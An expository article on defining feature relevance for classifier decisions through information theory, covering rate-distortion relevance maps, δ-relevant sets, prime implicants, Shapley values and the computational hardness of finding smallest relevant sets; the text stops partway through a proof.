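# Defining feature relevance with information theory: relevance maps as solutions of an optimisation problem

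## Classifiers, relevance maps and the information theory they borrow

A relevance map marks which parts of an input mattered for a machine-learning model's decision. For a photograph, it is usually a heatmap over the pixels, and for a sentence it is a number per word. Researchers have devised many methods for producing such maps. Researchers in a smaller line of work first define what the numbers should mean, using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and compression. They treat the map as the solution of an optimisation problem in which as few parts of the input as possible are kept while the model's decision stays nearly the same.

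The model is a classifier, a function $\Phi$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a score $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1 for the class under study. The input consists of $d$ features, which may be pixels, words or table columns. Most classifiers of interest are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with weights learned from examples. People can learn very little from the weights about why a score is high.

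Kutyniok (2021), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Validate Deep Learning-Based Algorithms*, uses the example of a classifier for monkeys. One photograph scores 0.97 and counts as a monkey; another scores 0.07 and does not. To explain the 0.97, someone picks a set $S$ of pixels as the relevant ones. Suppose Alice sends Bob only the pixels in $S$, and Bob fills in the rest with random values. The classifier gives Bob's image 0.91, close to the original score, so the pixels in $S$ were enough, or almost enough, for it to classify the image as a monkey.

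Alice can express her choice as a mask, a vector $s$ with one entry per feature. An entry of 1 keeps the feature, 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the original value with its replacement. A relevance map is any assignment of scores to the features of one input, so a mask is one kind of relevance map.

Other kinds of relevance map came earlier. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by how fast $\Phi(x)$ changes as that pixel changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the classifier's score backwards through the network to the pixels, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around the input. These methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was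 below 0.5. Without a definition of relevance, we cannot say which of two conflicting maps is wrong.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its basic quantity, entropy, measures how uncertain one is about an outcome $Y$ when one knows only the probabilities:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

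Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One bit is about 0.693 nats. If half of the photos in a collection show monkeys, the label of a random photo has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% show monkeys, the entropy drops to 0.469 bits, since guessing "monkey" is usually right. If all of them show monkeys, the entropy is zero.

Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, this formula is the only one that meets three mild requirements on a measure of uncertainty. He added, "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." Definitions of relevance can fairly be judged the same way.

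Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once one knows another variable $X$:

$$H(Y\mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log p(y\mid x).$$

Take the balanced collection again, and let $X$ record whether a certain patch of the photo is brown. Suppose brown goes with monkeys and not-brown with everything else nine times out of ten. Whatever the patch looks like, the odds on the label are now 90 to 10, so 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. Mutual information is the reduction:

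$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

It is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$ and never negative. (A particular observation can leave one less sure than before. The average over observations cannot.)

The last quantity, Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

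The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(P \| Q)$ can be read as the average number of extra bits per outcome needed when a code is designed for $Q$ but the outcomes follow $P$. For $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$ it is 0.531 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.737 bits, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information is itself a divergence, between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018, *Learning to Explain*). In the example, the four combinations of patch and label have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. If patch and label were independent, each probability would be 0.25. The divergence between the two distributions is again 0.531 bits.

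### Shannon's rate-distortion function

Exact storage is often more than anyone needs. A compressed photograph throws away detail that the eye hardly misses, and the same goes for music. Shannon asked how far such lossy compression can go. Let $X$ be the source, $\hat X$ the reconstruction, and $d(x,\hat x)$ a measure of how bad it is to get $\hat x$ in place of $x$. The rate-distortion function is the least mutual information between source and reconstruction that keeps the average error within a permitted level $D$:

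$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat X).$$

The 1948 paper gives this definition and proves that a channel that carries at least $R(D)$ bits can deliver the source with an average error arbitrarily close to $D$, while a channel that carries less cannot. *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (Shannon, 1959) develops the theory for sources with finitely many symbols and calls $R$ the "equivalent rate" of the source at a tolerated distortion.

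Storing a long record of fair coin tosses exactly takes 1 bit per toss. If errors in 10% of the tosses are acceptable, the obvious scheme is to store 80% of the record and guess the rest. Half the guesses are wrong, so the scheme reaches the 10% error limit using 0.8 bits per toss. Shannon's function gives the lower limit for any code at this error rate, $R(0.1) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits per toss. Codes that work on long blocks of tosses at once can approach this limit.

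The work on relevance maps uses this trade-off but defines its terms differently. The rate is the number of features kept, and the distortion is the change in the classifier score, not the damage to the picture. Shannon's theory allows this choice of distortion. He remarked that for speech and music the listener's ear and brain determine the right measure of error, and in a relevance map the classifier takes the listener's place. The choice of rate departs further from his theory. A mask that keeps some pixels and randomises the others closely resembles the obvious scheme for the coin tosses, and a count of pixels is not a mutual information, so Shannon's theorem about the best achievable rate does not apply.

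### Three questions under one word

"Which features are relevant?" can mean at least three things:

1. Which features does this model use on this input?
2. Which features carry information about the true label?
3. Which features matter across a whole dataset?

A feature can carry information about the label without affecting a classifier's decision. If most monkey photos in a collection also show leaves, for example, then leaves carry information about the label. One classifier may react only to faces, while another may react to the leaves. A correct map of the second classifier's decision has to mark the leaves, even though relying on them makes the classifier a bad one. A model can also use a feature that carries no information about the label by itself, because the feature helps to cancel noise in another one (statisticians call this a suppressor variable).

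The features that matter for a single input can differ from those that matter across a dataset. Suppose three features take the values 0 or 1, and the output is $(X_1 \wedge X_2) \vee X_3$, which is 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is. Across all eight possible inputs, every feature can affect the output. But on the input $(0,0,1)$, $X_3$ alone determines the output, and on $(1,1,0)$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine it together. Relevance maps are meant to show which features matter for a single input. Chen and colleagues call this task instancewise feature selection, to distinguish it from ordinary feature selection, which ranks features once for an entire labelled dataset.

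### What counted as a definition before 2019

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) wrote the central paper on this subject, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. In the introduction, they complain that researchers had mostly judged relevance maps by whether the marked features looked right to a human, and claim that nobody had yet formally defined what makes an input feature relevant for a classification decision.

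Philosophers had worked on the general notion of relevance since Keynes in 1921. Bell and Wang (2000), in *A Formalism for Relevance and Its Application in Feature Subset Selection*, quote Gärdenfors for the idea these accounts share, that a piece of evidence is relevant to a hypothesis if adding it to what one already knows changes the hypothesis's likelihood. Machine learning had its own definitions, made for feature selection, the task of choosing which columns of a table to give a learning algorithm.

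The best known of these come from Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*. They refer to the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities. A feature $X_i$ is strongly relevant if dropping it alone makes that ideal classifier worse. Formally, writing $X_{-i}$ for all the other features, some combination of values with positive probability must satisfy

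$$p(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i,\, X_{-i}=x_{-i}) \ne p(Y=y \mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}).$$

A feature is weakly relevant if it fails this test but passes it against some subset of the other features. All remaining features are irrelevant.

Kohavi and John needed two grades of relevance, strong and weak, to handle cases like this one. There are five yes/no features. $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$, and the eight possible inputs are equally likely. The label is 1 exactly when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ. Under one older definition, a feature is relevant if it changes the odds on the label on its own, and no feature here does. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have zero mutual information with the label, although together they determine it and carry a full bit of information about it. Under another older definition, all five features are relevant. On Kohavi and John's account,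 $X_1$ is strongly relevant, $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant because each can stand in for the other, and $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant. Relevance therefore belongs to sets of features, and a score computed for each feature in isolation can miss it entirely.

Bell and Wang wanted degrees instead of grades. They define the relevance of $X$ to $Y$ as the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that $X$ removes,

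$$r(X;Y) = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for full dependence. For the brown patch it is 0.531. They also define an "instance relevance" between single values of two variables, whose average gives the formula above. That looks closer to a relevance map, but the probabilities still describe the data.

The 2019 claim is partly right, because none of these definitions contains $\Phi$. They concern how the data relate to the label, whereas a relevance map concerns what one trained function does with one input. Even so, the claim is a little too strong. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had given a formal definition that let $Y$ be the model's own output and asked, for each input separately, which subset of features was most informative about that output.

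### Shapley values: dividing a total

Macdonald and colleagues do single out Shapley values as resting on more than human intuition. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out the winnings of a cooperative game, and the SHAP method of 2017 made them popular for explaining models. The players are the features. One first needs a value function $v(S)$, the prediction when only the features in $S$ are present. Then one adds the features one at a time, notes how much each raises the value on arrival, and averages over all orders of arrival:

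$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The shares add up exactly to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no features present.

In the earlier example $(X_1 \wedge X_2) \vee X_3$, with input $(1,1,1)$ and fair coin flips replacing absent features, the expected output is 0.625 when all features are absent and 1 when all are present. Of the 0.375 difference, $X_3$ receives about 0.208, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ receive about 0.083 each. But $X_3$ alone fixes the output at 1, so the smallest sufficient set contains only $X_3$. Both answers are correct because dividing credit and choosing a sufficient set are different tasks, and neither answer should be used to grade the other.

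The axioms behind Shapley values specify how to divide the total, but not what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey compare two common choices, which draw the absent features either from a fixed reference distribution regardless of the present ones, or from the data conditional on the present ones. The two can agree in general only when the features are independent, and otherwise they give different Shapley values for the same model and input. Any method that hides features, including the optimisation methods, has the same problem.

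### Fidelity and sparsity

A mask in those methods must meet two requirements, fidelity and sparsity. Fidelity means that the kept features preserve the decision. In the rate-distortion explanation of 2019, the classifier score must stay nearly constant when random values replace all the other features. Sparsity means that the mask keeps few features. Neither requirement is very useful alone, because keeping the whole photograph preserves the score perfectly but explains nothing, and an empty mask is as sparse as possible.

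Research on feature selection had arrived at a similar pair of criteria for whole datasets. Bell and Wang look for a subset with the least joint entropy among those that preserve the information needed for learning. Kohavi and John describe how an unchecked preference for small sets can go wrong. FOCUS, an early selection algorithm, looks for the smallest set of features that determines every label in the training data. If the data are medical records that include social security numbers, FOCUS will pick the social security number because it identifies each patient, even though it is useless for diagnosing new patients.

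The two demands conflict, so one is capped while the other is minimised. Macdonald and colleagues first cap the distortion and look for the smallest set of features that stays within the cap. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, caps the number of kept features and looks for the least distortion. In both versions, the user has to choose the cap.

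## Relevance as a score that survives random replacement of the other features

Macdonald and colleagues turn fidelity, the demand that the kept features preserve the decision, into a number in four steps:

1. Choose a set $S$ of features of the input $x$.
2. Draw a random input $n$ from a reference distribution $\mathcal V$, for example one that sets every pixel by chance.
3. Build a new input $y$ that has the values of $x$ on $S$ and the values of $n$ everywhere else. They call $y$ the obfuscation of $x$.
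4. Take half the squared difference between the two scores, and average it over many draws of $n$.

The result is the expected distortion of $S$:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\bigl(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\bigr)^2\right].$$

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so $D(S)$ lies between 0 and 0.5. A rise in the score counts as much as a fall of the same size.

In the story of Alice and Bob, $S$ is the set of pixels that Alice sends, and $y$ is the image that Bob completes at random. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, add that Alice may send only a limited number of pixels, so she should send those that mattered most for the score. Her original photo scored 0.97 and Bob's image 0.91, which contributes $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.06^2 = 0.0018$ to the average. If another random filling dropped the score to 0.07, it would contribute 0.405, which is 225 times as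 much for a drop 15 times as large. One such filling in a hundred would contribute more than the other ninety-nine combined if each of those lowered the score by 0.06. A set that usually works but occasionally fails badly can therefore still have a high distortion.

The rate-distortion function is then the size of the smallest set that stays within a permitted distortion $\epsilon$:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\bigl\{\,|S| \;:\; S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\; D(S)\le\epsilon\,\bigr\}.$$

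The minimum always exists, because keeping the whole input gives zero distortion. It can only fall or stay level as $\epsilon$ grows.

$D(S)$ measures changes in the score, but a small distortion also limits how often the label changes. Suppose the classifier calls anything above 0.5 a monkey. One of Bob's images loses the label only if it scores at least 0.47 below the original, which makes its distortion at least $\tfrac12\cdot 0.47^2 \approx 0.11$. If $D(S)$, the average distortion, is 0.01, then at most about 9% of the fillings can lose the label. A stable label doesn't guarantee a small distortion, because the score can vary between 0.55 and 0.97 without changing the label.

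(The factor ½ is a convention. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta drop it, so their distortions are twice as large for the same set.)

### Boolean functions and δ-relevant sets

The definition is easiest to check on a Boolean function, where every feature is 0 or 1 and so is the output. Let a fair coin flip replace each hidden feature. A set $S$ is δ-relevant for $\Phi$ and $x$ if

$$P\bigl(\Phi(y)=\Phi(x)\mid y_S = x_S\bigr)\ge\delta,$$

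where $y_S = x_S$ means that $y$ agrees with $x$ on $S$. In words, the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in $S$ are fixed and the rest are random.

The two definitions agree here. The squared change in the output is 0 if the output stays the same and 1 if it flips, so its average is the probability of a flip. Therefore

$$D(S) = \tfrac12\Bigl(1 - P\bigl(\Phi(y)=\Phi(x)\mid y_S = x_S\bigr)\Bigr),$$

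and the probability is at least δ exactly when $D(S)\le(1-\delta)/2$. A demand of 90% reliability, for example, corresponds to a cap of 0.05 on the distortion.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, use the function

$$\Phi(x) = (x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$$

to show that a small neural network can compute the same thing as a logical circuit. The output is 1 if the first two features are both 1, or if the third is 0. It differs from the function used earlier for Shapley values only by the "not". Take the input $x=(1,1,1)$. The output is 1, and it is 1 because of the first two features, since $\neg x_3$ is 0.

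There are eight possible sets $S$. If only $x_1$ is fixed, for instance, there are four possible completions. Only $(1,0,1)$ gives the output 0, so the output stays the same with probability 0.75.

| Fixed features $S$ | Completions with output 1 | Probability of keeping the output | $D(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |
| {1} | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| {2} | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
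| {3} | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| {1,2} | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {2,3} | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rate-distortion function $R(\epsilon)$ follows from the last column. It is 2 for $\epsilon < 0.125$, and the set {1,2} achieves it. It is 1 for $0.125 \le \epsilon < 0.1875$, where either {1} or {2} achieves it, and 0 for $\epsilon \ge 0.1875$.

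That last value means that the empty set qualifies as an explanation when δ = 0.6. The function outputs 1 on five of its eight inputs, so a completely random input gives the same output with probability 0.625. To learn anything about this input, one has to set δ above 0.625.

### Fixing a feature can raise the distortion

Telling Bob more about the input can, surprisingly, increase the distortion, as the row for {3} shows. The distortion is 0.1875 with nothing fixed and twice that, 0.375, with $x_3$ fixed at its true value of 1. Fixing $x_3$ at 1 rules out the four inputs with $x_3=0$, all of which give the output 1, and only one of the four remaining inputs gives 1.

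Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, trace this to the form of the probability, which is the number of matching inputs that keep the output unchanged divided by the number of all matching inputs. Fixing another feature shrinks both numbers, so the fraction can rise or fall. Here it falls from 5/8 to 1/4.

For this input, $x_3=1$ is evidence against the output. Some other kinds of relevance map would give it a negative score, but mask entries range from 0 to 1. The best masks for this input give $x_3$ a 0, the same score they would give a feature that the function ignores.

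Leaving $x_3$ out of the set also affects the score. The set {1} keeps the output in 75% of completions partly because the coin flip sets $x_3$ to 0 half of the time, which removes the evidence against the output. If we also hold $x_3$ at its true value, fixing $x_1$ keeps the output in only 50% of completions. So a set can have a low distortion partly because the random replacement removed evidence against the output, and we can't tell this from $D(S)$ alone.

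The effect of fixing a single feature depends on which others are fixed. Fixing $x_1$ lowers the distortion by 0.0625 if nothing else is fixed, by 0.125 if one of the other two features is fixed, and by 0.25 if both are. Fixing $x_3$ raises it by 0.1875, by 0.125 or not at all. None of these numbers is a better measure of a feature's own relevance than the others. The definition gives a value to each set of features, so a heatmap with one number per pixel has to compress those values somehow.

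Even membership in the best set is weak evidence of relevance, because there may be more than one best set. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs 1 if a string of eight bits contains three zeros in a row. The input 01000010 has zeros in positions 3 to 6, so fixing positions 3, 4 and 5 guarantees the output, and so does fixing 4, 5 and 6. A mask that shows the first set gives position 6 a 0, although position 6 belongs to an equally good explanation. So a zero in an optimal mask means that the feature is unnecessary given the features the mask keeps, but the feature may still have played a part.

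### The strict case: prime implicants

At δ = 1 the definition no longer depends on random replacement. A set is 1-relevant if fixing its features guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Logicians call such a sufficient set an implicant, and a prime implicant if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. For $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the only prime implicant is {1,2}. At $(1,1,0)$ there are two, {1,2} and {3}, so the smallest explanation is $x_3$ alone.

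If fixing the features in an implicant $S$ guarantees the output, then fixing more features preserves the guarantee. δ-relevant sets do not have the analogous property in general. A simple search for a small implicant can therefore start with the whole input, try to drop each feature in turn, and keep a feature only if dropping it would break the guarantee. No proper subset of the resulting set is an implicant.

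For δ below 1, the same search can stop too early. Let $\Phi$ be 1 if two yes/no features agree, and take the input $(1,1)$. Let each replacement value now be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. Fixing both features always preserves the output. Dropping either one preserves it only if the replacement value is 1, which has probability 0.1. If both are dropped, they agree with probability $0.1^2+0.9^2=0.82$. At δ = 0.8, the search therefore stops with two features, although zero would do.

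Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, therefore distinguish locally minimal sets, which stop being relevant if any single feature is removed, from subset-minimal sets, which contain no smaller relevant set. The two notions coincide at δ = 1. In their experiments on decision trees and other simple classifiers, they report only rare cases where a locally minimal set was not also subset-minimal. They did not test image networks, so these results are weak evidence about them.

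The 2021 paper by Izza and colleagues also proposes a variant that caps the probability that a completely random input matches $x$ on $S$ *and* flips the output, rather than the probability of a flip given a match on $S$. This joint probability can never rise as $S$ grows. In the table's example, it is 0.375 for both the empty set and {3}, whereas the distortion doubles from the first to the second.

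But I think the joint probability loses much of its meaning, because a random input matches $k$ fixed yes/no features with probability $2^{-k}$, which falls as $k$ grows, whatever the features are. Any seven features bring it below 0.01, even if the function ignores all seven.

Explanations can be smaller when δ is below 1. In an example from Izza and colleagues' 2022 paper, a small decision tree has three features, and two must be fixed to guarantee its prediction on one input. Fixing only one of those two preserves the prediction in 15 of 16 completions, or 93.75%, so at δ = 0.93 the explanation needs one feature instead of two. In the string example, a guarantee requires fixing three positions, but fixing only the two middle zeros preserves the output in 75% of completions.

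For images the difference is much larger. Wäldchen and colleagues point to adversarial patches, small stickers that change a classifier's prediction when placed in the picture. A set of pixels that leaves room for such a patch is not an implicant, because one of the permitted completions contains the patch. Prime implicants therefore have to cover large parts of the image, however small the monkey is. Random replacement almost never produces a working patch, so a δ-relevant set with δ < 1 can leave room for one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a proof that the decision cannot change needs δ = 1, because a set with δ = 0.99 offers no protection against an opponent who picks a completion from the remaining 1%.

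Two other methods are similar. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2018, are rules of the form "if these features have these values, the prediction holds with probability at least δ". Among such rules, they prefer the one that applies to the most inputs. Under coin flips, a rule on $k$ features applies to a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs, so the rule that applies to the most inputs also fixes the fewest features. The main difference is that anchors draw random inputs from the neighbourhood of $x$. Khosravi and colleagues' sufficient explanations of 2019 require only that the *average* score stays on the same side of the threshold. For a Boolean function under coin flips, this is nearly the same as setting δ = ½, and the empty set already meets the requirement for the input $(1,1,1)$ above.

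### Bias, variance and the value of a coalition

Distortion mixes two ways for a set to fail. Macdonald and colleagues separate them:

$$D(S) = \tfrac12\bigl(\Phi(x)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)]\bigr)^2 + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}[\Phi(y)].$$

The first term is half the squared bias, which is large if the average score over the random fillings is far from the original score. The second is half the variance, which is large if the score jumps about from one filling to the next. For the empty set in the table, the average output is 0.625, and the terms are

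$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.375^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.625\cdot 0.375 = 0.0703 + 0.1172 = 0.1875.$$

So more than half of the distortion comes from variation in the output. The sets {1} and {3} have the same variance term, 0.0938, but their bias terms are 0.0313 and 0.2813, respectively. With $x_3$ fixed, the output is usually wrong.

The variance term matters most for classifiers with graded scores. Suppose an input scores 0.5 and, with $S$ fixed, half of the fillings score 0 and the other half score 1. The average is 0.5, so the bias is zero, but every filling's score differs from the original by 0.5. The distortion is 0.125, which comes entirely from the variance term.

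The split also shows how the definition relates to Shapley values. For the value of a set (or coalition) of features, Kononenko and colleagues proposed in 2010 to use the average output with $S$ fixed minus the average output with everything random:

$$\nu(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(y)\mid y_S=x_S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)].$$

For Boolean functions, Wäldchen and colleagues show that $S$ is δ-relevant exactly when

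$$\bigl|\nu(S)+\mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)]-\Phi(x)\bigr|\le 1-\delta.$$

In the example, $\nu(\{1\})$ is $0.75-0.625=0.125$. The left-hand side is $|0.125+0.625-1|=0.25$, so {1} is δ-relevant up to δ = 0.75, in agreement with the table. The quantity inside the absolute value is the bias, up to its sign. For a Boolean function the bias determines the variance, so $\nu$ determines $D$. The bias doesn't determine the variance for graded scores, and the set in the previous paragraph would count as perfect under $\nu$.

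The same coalition values give Shapley values of 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208 for the three features. Unlike the entries of a mask, Shapley values can be negative, as the one for $x_3$ is.

### How far the comparison with Shannon goes

Wäldchen and colleagues are rightly cautious about the term "rate-distortion". Their 2019 preprint, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, puts it in quotation marks, and the matching sentence in the journal version mentions only a trade-off.

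The number of features can be far from the number of bits Alice has to send. In the string example, she sends three zeros, which takes 3 bits, but Bob also has to know where they go. There are 56 ways to choose three positions out of eight, so the positions take another 5.8 bits. Her compressed message therefore takes 8.8 bits, more than the 8 bits in the whole string.

Shannon's theory also concerns a source that produces many inputs at random, whereas here the input $x$ is fixed and only Bob's fillings are random. For a single fixed input, the mutual information in Shannon's formula would be zero at every distortion, because there is no uncertainty about the input.

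The analogy still fails if $x$ varies. Suppose all eight inputs of $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ are equally likely, and Alice wants Bob to end up with some input that has the same output as hers. The efficient code sends the output itself instead of feature values. Shannon's function at zero distortion is then the entropy of the output, 0.954 bits per input. This code compresses very well but explains nothing. Sets of features are useful as explanations because Alice may send only original feature values and Bob has to fill in the rest blindly. Shannon's theory has neither restriction. If Bob could use the classifier to choose his filling, he could often produce an input classified as a monkey without any help from Alice.

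$R(\epsilon)$ has no coding theorem behind it and, unlike Shannon's function, need not be convex. In Shannon's setting, one can use a finer code for part of a long record and a coarser one for the rest, so each further bit reduces the distortion by no more than the one before. A single input can't be divided in this way. In the example, the first feature lowers the distortion by 0.0625 and the second lowers it by a further 0.125.

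The rest of the analogy is still useful because it makes relevance depend on a tolerance for distortion, so the answer is a curve instead of a single set of features. The curve also gives a common scale for comparing relevance maps from any method. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) treats a relevance map as a greedy strategy for computing the curve, which fixes features in order of decreasing score and records the distortion at each step. In the example, a map that ranks the features 1, 2, 3 gives distortions of 0.1875, 0.125, 0 and 0 with zero to three features fixed, the lowest possible at every size. A map that ranks them 3, 1, 2 gives 0.1875, 0.375, 0.25 and 0. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first map needs two features and the second needs all three.

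No map can do better than the true curve, so each map gives an upper bound on $R(\epsilon)$. With three features, we can check the bound against all eight sets. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has $2^{784}$ sets of pixels, which is too many to check, and even a single value of $D(S)$ can be hard to compute exactly.

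## How hard it is to find the smallest relevant set

With three yes/no features, a table of eight rows is enough to find the smallest relevant set. Wäldchen and colleagues studied how much harder the task gets as the number of features grows. They asked whether, for a given classifier, input $x$ and number $k$, there is a δ-relevant set with at most $k$ features. They wrote the classifier as a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and replaced the hidden features with fair coin flips. They proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ for every δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1, so we should not expect an algorithm that solves it exactly and quickly for every classifier.

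### A search with a count inside it

Complexity classes group problems by how the work they require grows with their size. P contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set so that it comes out true. Checking one proposed setting is easy, but a formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ settings, and every known algorithm needs exponential time on some formulas. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. P would then equal NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

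A typical problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. Finding one such setting no longer proves that the answer is yes, and the answer may depend on a single setting out of $2^{100}$.

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves any problem of a given class in one step. $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ contains the problems for which an algorithm with a PP oracle can check a short proof that the answer is yes in polynomial time. In some problems of planning under uncertainty, for example, the proof is a plan, and checking it means working out how likely it is to succeed.

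For relevant sets, the short proof is the set $S$ itself. The NP part of the difficulty comes from the number of candidate sets, and the PP part comes from computing, for a single candidate, the fraction of completions that keep the output. Izza and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that even deciding whether one given set is δ-relevant is at least as hard as every problem in PP.

To prove completeness, Wäldchen and colleagues also had to show that every problem in $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ can be rewritten as a question about relevant sets. They start from a problem already known to be complete, which is to decide whether we can set the first $k$ variables of a formula so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables make it true. We choose the values in that problem, but when we look for a relevant set, the values come from $x$ and we choose only which features to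 hold fixed.

The proof handles this difference by giving each of the $k$ variables a twin. In the input $x$, the variable is 0 and its twin is 1. The new classifier returns the formula's value if all variables agree with their twins, and otherwise outputs 1 exactly half of the time. Among the completions where they agree, holding the variable forces the value 0, and holding the twin forces the value 1. The other completions are evenly split, so they don't affect whether the total is above or below ½. Further additions to the formula shift the threshold from ½ to δ and ensure that holding any other features gives no advantage when the set is small.

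### Sampling replaces the count but not the search

Someone who asks for δ = 0.9 will rarely mind a set that reaches 0.899, and the choice of 0.9 was somewhat arbitrary. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define an easier problem with a probability gap γ. The answer must be "yes" if some set of at most $k$ features is δ-relevant, and "no" if no such set is (δ − γ)-relevant. If neither condition holds, either answer is acceptable.

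With a gap, sampling can replace the exact count. To test a set $S$, draw

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln 3}{\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

random completions and accept $S$ if the fraction that keeps the output is at least δ − γ/2. For δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, this means 220 completions and a pass mark of 85%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, then limits the chance of a wrong verdict to one third, both for sets that reach 0.9 and for sets below 0.8. More samples make the error as small as one likes.

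BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. The gap therefore lowers the complexity of the relevant-set problem from $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ to $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{BPP}}$. Many complexity theorists suspect that BPP equals P, in which case the count would add very little to the difficulty.

The number of samples in the formula doesn't depend on the number of features, but the number of possible sets does. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $2.3\times 10^{22}$ sets of ten pixels. By the same inequality, only about 11,200 samples per set would be enough to judge all of them correctly with 99% probability. But even a computer that could check a billion sets per second would need more than 700,000 years to check them all.

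### No guarantee of an approximately smallest set

A user might also accept a set that is somewhat larger than necessary. An algorithm has approximation factor $c$ if it always returns a set at most $c$ times the size of the smallest one. Keeping all $d$ features achieves the factor $d$. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves the factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This holds even with a probability gap.

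Macdonald and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof without the gap. It turns any satisfiability problem into a question about relevant sets. Take a formula $F$ with $d = 100$ variables, and let δ = 0.9. The proof builds a classifier whose yes/no features fall into two blocks. One block has

$$q=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{d}{1-\delta}\right\rceil = 10$$

copies of every variable, which makes $k' = dq = 1000$ features. The other block has $m'+p$ features $v_i$. For δ = 0.9, $p$ is 1, and $m'$ can be any number from 1000 upwards that grows only polynomially with $d$. The classifier is

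$$\Phi = F\bigl(u^{(1)}\wedge\dots\wedge u^{(q)}\bigr)\;\vee\;\bigl(v_1\wedge v_2\wedge\dots\wedge v_{m'+p}\bigr).$$

Each variable of $F$ is set to the AND of its ten copies, so it is 1 only if all ten are 1. The input $x$ sets every feature to 1, which makes the long conjunction of the $v_i$ true, so the output is 1 whatever $F$ is.

Suppose some setting of the variables makes $F$ true. We want to force this setting, but $x$ contains only ones, so we can't hold any feature at 0. Instead, we hold all ten copies of each variable that should be 1 and leave the copies of the other variables random. The ten copies of a variable that should be 0 all come up 1 with a probability of only 1/1024. There are at most 100 such variables, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most 100/1024, or 9.8%. The output therefore stays 1 with a probability of more than 0.9, and we have held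 at most 1000 features.

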